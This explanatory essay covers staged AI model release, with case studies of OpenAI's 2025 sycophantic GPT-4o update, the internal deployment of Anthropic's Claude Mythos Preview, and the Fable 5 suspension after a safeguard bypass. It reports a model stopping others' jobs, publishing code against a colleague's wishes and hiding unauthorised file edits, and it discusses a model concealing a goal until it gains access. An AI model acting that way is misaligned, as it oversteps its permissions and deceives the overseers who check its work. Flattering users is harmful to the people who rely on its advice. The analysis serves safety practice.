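The company first chooses who gets the model. A random sample of ordinary users best predicts what will happen later, because most later users will be like them. Hand-picked partners with their own security staff are less typical, but they can better spot a fault and limit the damage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first approach, an A/B test in which a small number of ChatGPT users try a new model. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the product.

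Before any user gets access, the company should also decide what to measure and which results will stop the release. The developer of a coding agent might stop the release if there is one confirmed attempt to get round a restriction, or if the new model claims unfinished work as finished 1.5 times as often as the old one. OpenAI's account lists what the company measured in its 2025 trials, but doesn't give any result that would have stopped a launch.

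Access then stays at the first level for a fixed period, even if the first day goes well, because some failures take time to appear. The OpenAI agents, for example, became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. The company also needs records to examine when something looks wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The same records could help it trace an alignment failure, though Anthropic admits that the rule has hurt it with customers.

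Finally, the company keeps the earlier version ready, with enough computers to serve everyone who would have to go back to it. That may be enough for a chatbot, but an agent may have jobs running and hold passwords, so someone also has to stop the jobs and cancel the passwords.

### What has changed since GPT-2

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. So it released a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model that November. thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but that the worry was very reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what it had.

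OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger model at each stage, and let anyone download the weights. It could delay the next release, but it couldn't withdraw a model that people had already downloaded or directly see what they did with their copies. A small model is also a poor guide to how a larger one will behave.

Companies now usually release a model to more users in stages instead. Everyone uses the same model on the company's own computers, so the company can monitor it and withdraw it. Some companies also introduce safeguards in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic planned to try new filters on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before relying on them for a stronger one, according to a passage that Willison quotes.

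### How much harm a small first stage prevents

In an invented example, a model has a fault that shows up once in 100,000 interactions. The company's monitoring detects one failure in five, and the company raises the alarm after three detections. On average, the model fails 3 × 5 = 15 times by then, however many people are using it. The company then needs two days to confirm the problem and withdraw the model.

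| | 50,000 interactions a day | 10 million interactions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 0.5 | 100 |
| Average time until the alarm | 30 days | Under 4 hours |
| Failures before the alarm | 15 | 15 |
| Failures during the two-day response | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 16 | 215 |

The small stage limits the damage done while the company reacts to the alarm, but it does not reduce the damage done before then. At the larger scale, a company that could withdraw the model within an hour would see only about four further failures, so a fast response can replace much of the protection of a small stage.

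A small stage is also slow to reveal the fault. In two weeks, the model will fail about seven times and monitoring will detect one or two of those failures. If failures occur independently, the chance of detecting at least three, enough to raise an alarm, is only about 17%. So the company would usually see no alarm and release the model to everyone with the fault still in it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the stage would have to last about nine weeks, which is longer than the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays at the top.

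Better monitoring helps at every scale. If it caught half of the failures, the alarm would come after six failures instead of 15. Acting on the first notice would also help, but it would cause more false alarms. If a single failure could do irreparable damage, though, an alarm after six would be too late, and the company has to prevent the failure or limit what the model can reach.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

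In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users. OpenAI says it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users found it supporting outright delusions and destructive ideas. This was an alignment failure because nobody had asked the model to harm anyone. OpenAI published two accounts of it within days.

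#### What changed in training

OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects. The case illustrates why a developer has to test the combined model, even after testing each change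 separately.

#### What the tests showed

The offline evaluations, which run without real users, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

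OpenAI had evaluations that could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track general progress than to stop a release. A model could therefore do badly on honesty and still meet every requirement for launch.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its change in tone and style, and didn't explicitly name flattery as a problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

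#### Five days from launch to withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI then watched user feedback and internal signals for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

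OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and about two more to fully withdraw the update. That is quick for a problem like flattery, but in this case it was blatant enough for many users to notice and object. A milder version might have stayed in ChatGPT for months.

OpenAI had the earlier version ready and withdrew the update successfully, but releasing it in stages gave little protection. After the small trial, the company took about a day to extend the update to a service that 500 million people used each week. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while the company reacted, but it might not have made the company react sooner, because the trial results it was watching were favourable.

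#### Why approval was the wrong measure

User approval matters commercially because people who like a chatbot tend to keep using it. Approval is a sensible measure of whether answers are clear or fast, but it can't detect flattery, because flattery itself wins approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that adapts its answers to quirks in the people judging them, so that the answers seem better without improving.

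The update made this worse because approval ratings helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A model trained to get good ratings will do well when it is tested on ratings, so the test won't reveal the problem.

Users also give approval too early, before they see how the advice turns out. A user who is told that quitting a job without savings is brave may give a thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting months later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users come to regret a decision, but it won't help when they stay satisfied because they never discover that what they were told is false.

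Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 55% of users in a trial prefer the new version, but it encourages one in 2,000 to do something dangerous. The trial would look like a clear success, even though releasing that version to 500 million users would put 250,000 people at risk.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was impressions rather than measurements and A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for flattery to the release process and said it would give more weight to its expert testers. It planned an earlier "alpha" stage for some releases, for volunteers who want to give feedback. It had kept quiet about this update because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it also said it would announce small updates, with their known limitations.

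The first of these promises matters most, because it lets a tester's unease stop a launch. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after its researchers objected to the model's dishonesty, which is at least consistent with that promise.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. It limited access because of the risk of misuse rather than alignment concerns. The model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic wanted software defenders to have it before attackers did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction.

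Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the first partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 partners to the original group of roughly 50 on 2 June. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

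A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals. For some customers, stages defined by what users are allowed to do have thus become permanent.

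#### What the first stages revealed about alignment

Mythos Preview is also one of the best-documented cases of early use revealing alignment failures, although alignment wasn't the reason for its limited release. The first users were Anthropic's staff. Before letting them use the model as an agent, the company held it back for 24 hours while a small team ran about a dozen sets of tests, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Wider internal use began on 24 February.

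Staff and automated monitors then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it published a colleague's code on a public website against the colleague's wishes. After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to change, it made sure its edits wouldn't appear in the files' history.

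Anthropic admits that the 24-hour review caught none of the most worrying behaviour. Its automated auditor didn't imitate very long working sessions well, though much of this behaviour occurred in them, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for the most obvious failures. Anthropic also says it wanted to limit the model to a few people during the review, but, as in any small first stage, they couldn't supply the variety of tasks that the whole staff later gave it.

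Small pilots with outside partners had also produced no reports of serious alignment incidents. During internal testing, the early versions hid a rule violation in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so a pilot of 20,000 interactions would most likely have contained no such case. Anthropic's staff used the model far more broadly, and software searched the records of its actions.

The company adjusted the training several times in response and saw no severe incidents of this kind with the final version. It still told partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that would be hard to reverse. Internal use worked as a first stage because Anthropic found the faults while it could still retrain the model, although its own systems and staff were exposed to the risk in the meantime.

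### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 went on general release on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

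The reason was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software weaknesses. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. This was misuse, and so again not an alignment failure, because the model had done what its users asked.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders heard much more of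 the company's side.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Anthropic could use the same controls to withdraw a model that deceived its users. The episode also gives some idea of how a withdrawal affects customers. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* warns firms that a model they depend on may disappear indefinitely and advises against relying on one tool for anything critical. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have reduced the disruption. Still, a company that knows how much a withdrawal will disrupt its customers may hesitate to withdraw a model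 when the evidence of a fault is unclear.

### Where stages give little protection

#### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse that last stage of release. After the GPT-4o episode, the Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator named Roetzer as saying, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. People can also remove the safeguards from their copies, and the developer won't see how they use them.

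Publishing a model's weights does help with detection, because outside researchers can then use methods that require access to them. A cautious developer could first offer the model on its own servers and publish the weights only after a long period of ordinary use. That would catch common faults while the developer could still fix them, but a fault that appeared after publication would remain in every downloaded copy.

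#### Early users who differ from later ones

Glasswing's partners were security professionals doing security work, so they could have used Mythos Preview for a year without learning whether it gave bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis. Volunteers for an alpha test aren't typical users either, since people who enjoy trying new models may be quicker to spot odd behaviour and less likely to depend on a model's answers.

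A random sample avoids this problem at first, but people's habits change. OpenAI says it saw much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the flattering update. Testing on a sample that was representative in 2024 would have understated the harm flattery could do in 2025. Companies can add vulnerable groups to the sample, but they have to know which groups those are.

#### Failures that need wider powers

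A model can't delete a database until someone gives it access to one. A company may go from 1,000 users to a million without a serious incident, then let the model run commands unsupervised and see a new kind of failure on the first day. The earlier record with a million users is hardly any evidence of how safely the model will run commands on its own.

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best aligned model so far by nearly every measure the company had, but Anthropic thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff trusted the model with more access and watched it less. Good results in one stage can therefore make a worse failure possible in the next.

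When an AI system gains a new power, such as a tool, the company could treat it as a new release. It could offer the power to a small group of users first, return to close monitoring and wait again before extending it to everyone. This is slow for a product that gains a new tool every month.

#### A model that waits

A model that hid a goal from its testers might keep hiding it through each stage of a release, gaining more access as it passed each one, until it had enough to achieve the goal. Anthropic found no significant evidence of such a goal in Mythos Preview. The incidents involving that model looked like reckless attempts to finish a task, and a model waiting for more access would have had good reason to avoid them.

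Adding more stages still can't rule this out, so a company that worries about it also needs limits on access that work even if the model misbehaves.

### What real use reveals

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports OpenAI's old argument that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from laboratory tests. The 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for their work. Anthropic has since added tests for some of that behaviour, but says it is still difficult to fully evaluate a model in such settings without real deployment.

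Better simulations might eventually weaken this argument. But replaying past conversations works less well for long agent tasks, where Anthropic's review also fell short.

The GPT-4o case is much weaker support for learning from real use. Real use revealed the flattery within days, but flattery isn't hard to test for. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but hadn't added a test for it to the release process. A company that plans to learn from real use should still run the tests it already knows how to build.

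Staged release also raises a question of consent, because developers learn about a model's failures from the people who use it. Anthropic's staff and partners knew that they were using an experimental model. Users of the updated GPT-4o received no announcement that the model had changed, so someone who asked about a risky plan that weekend had little reason to distrust the praise.
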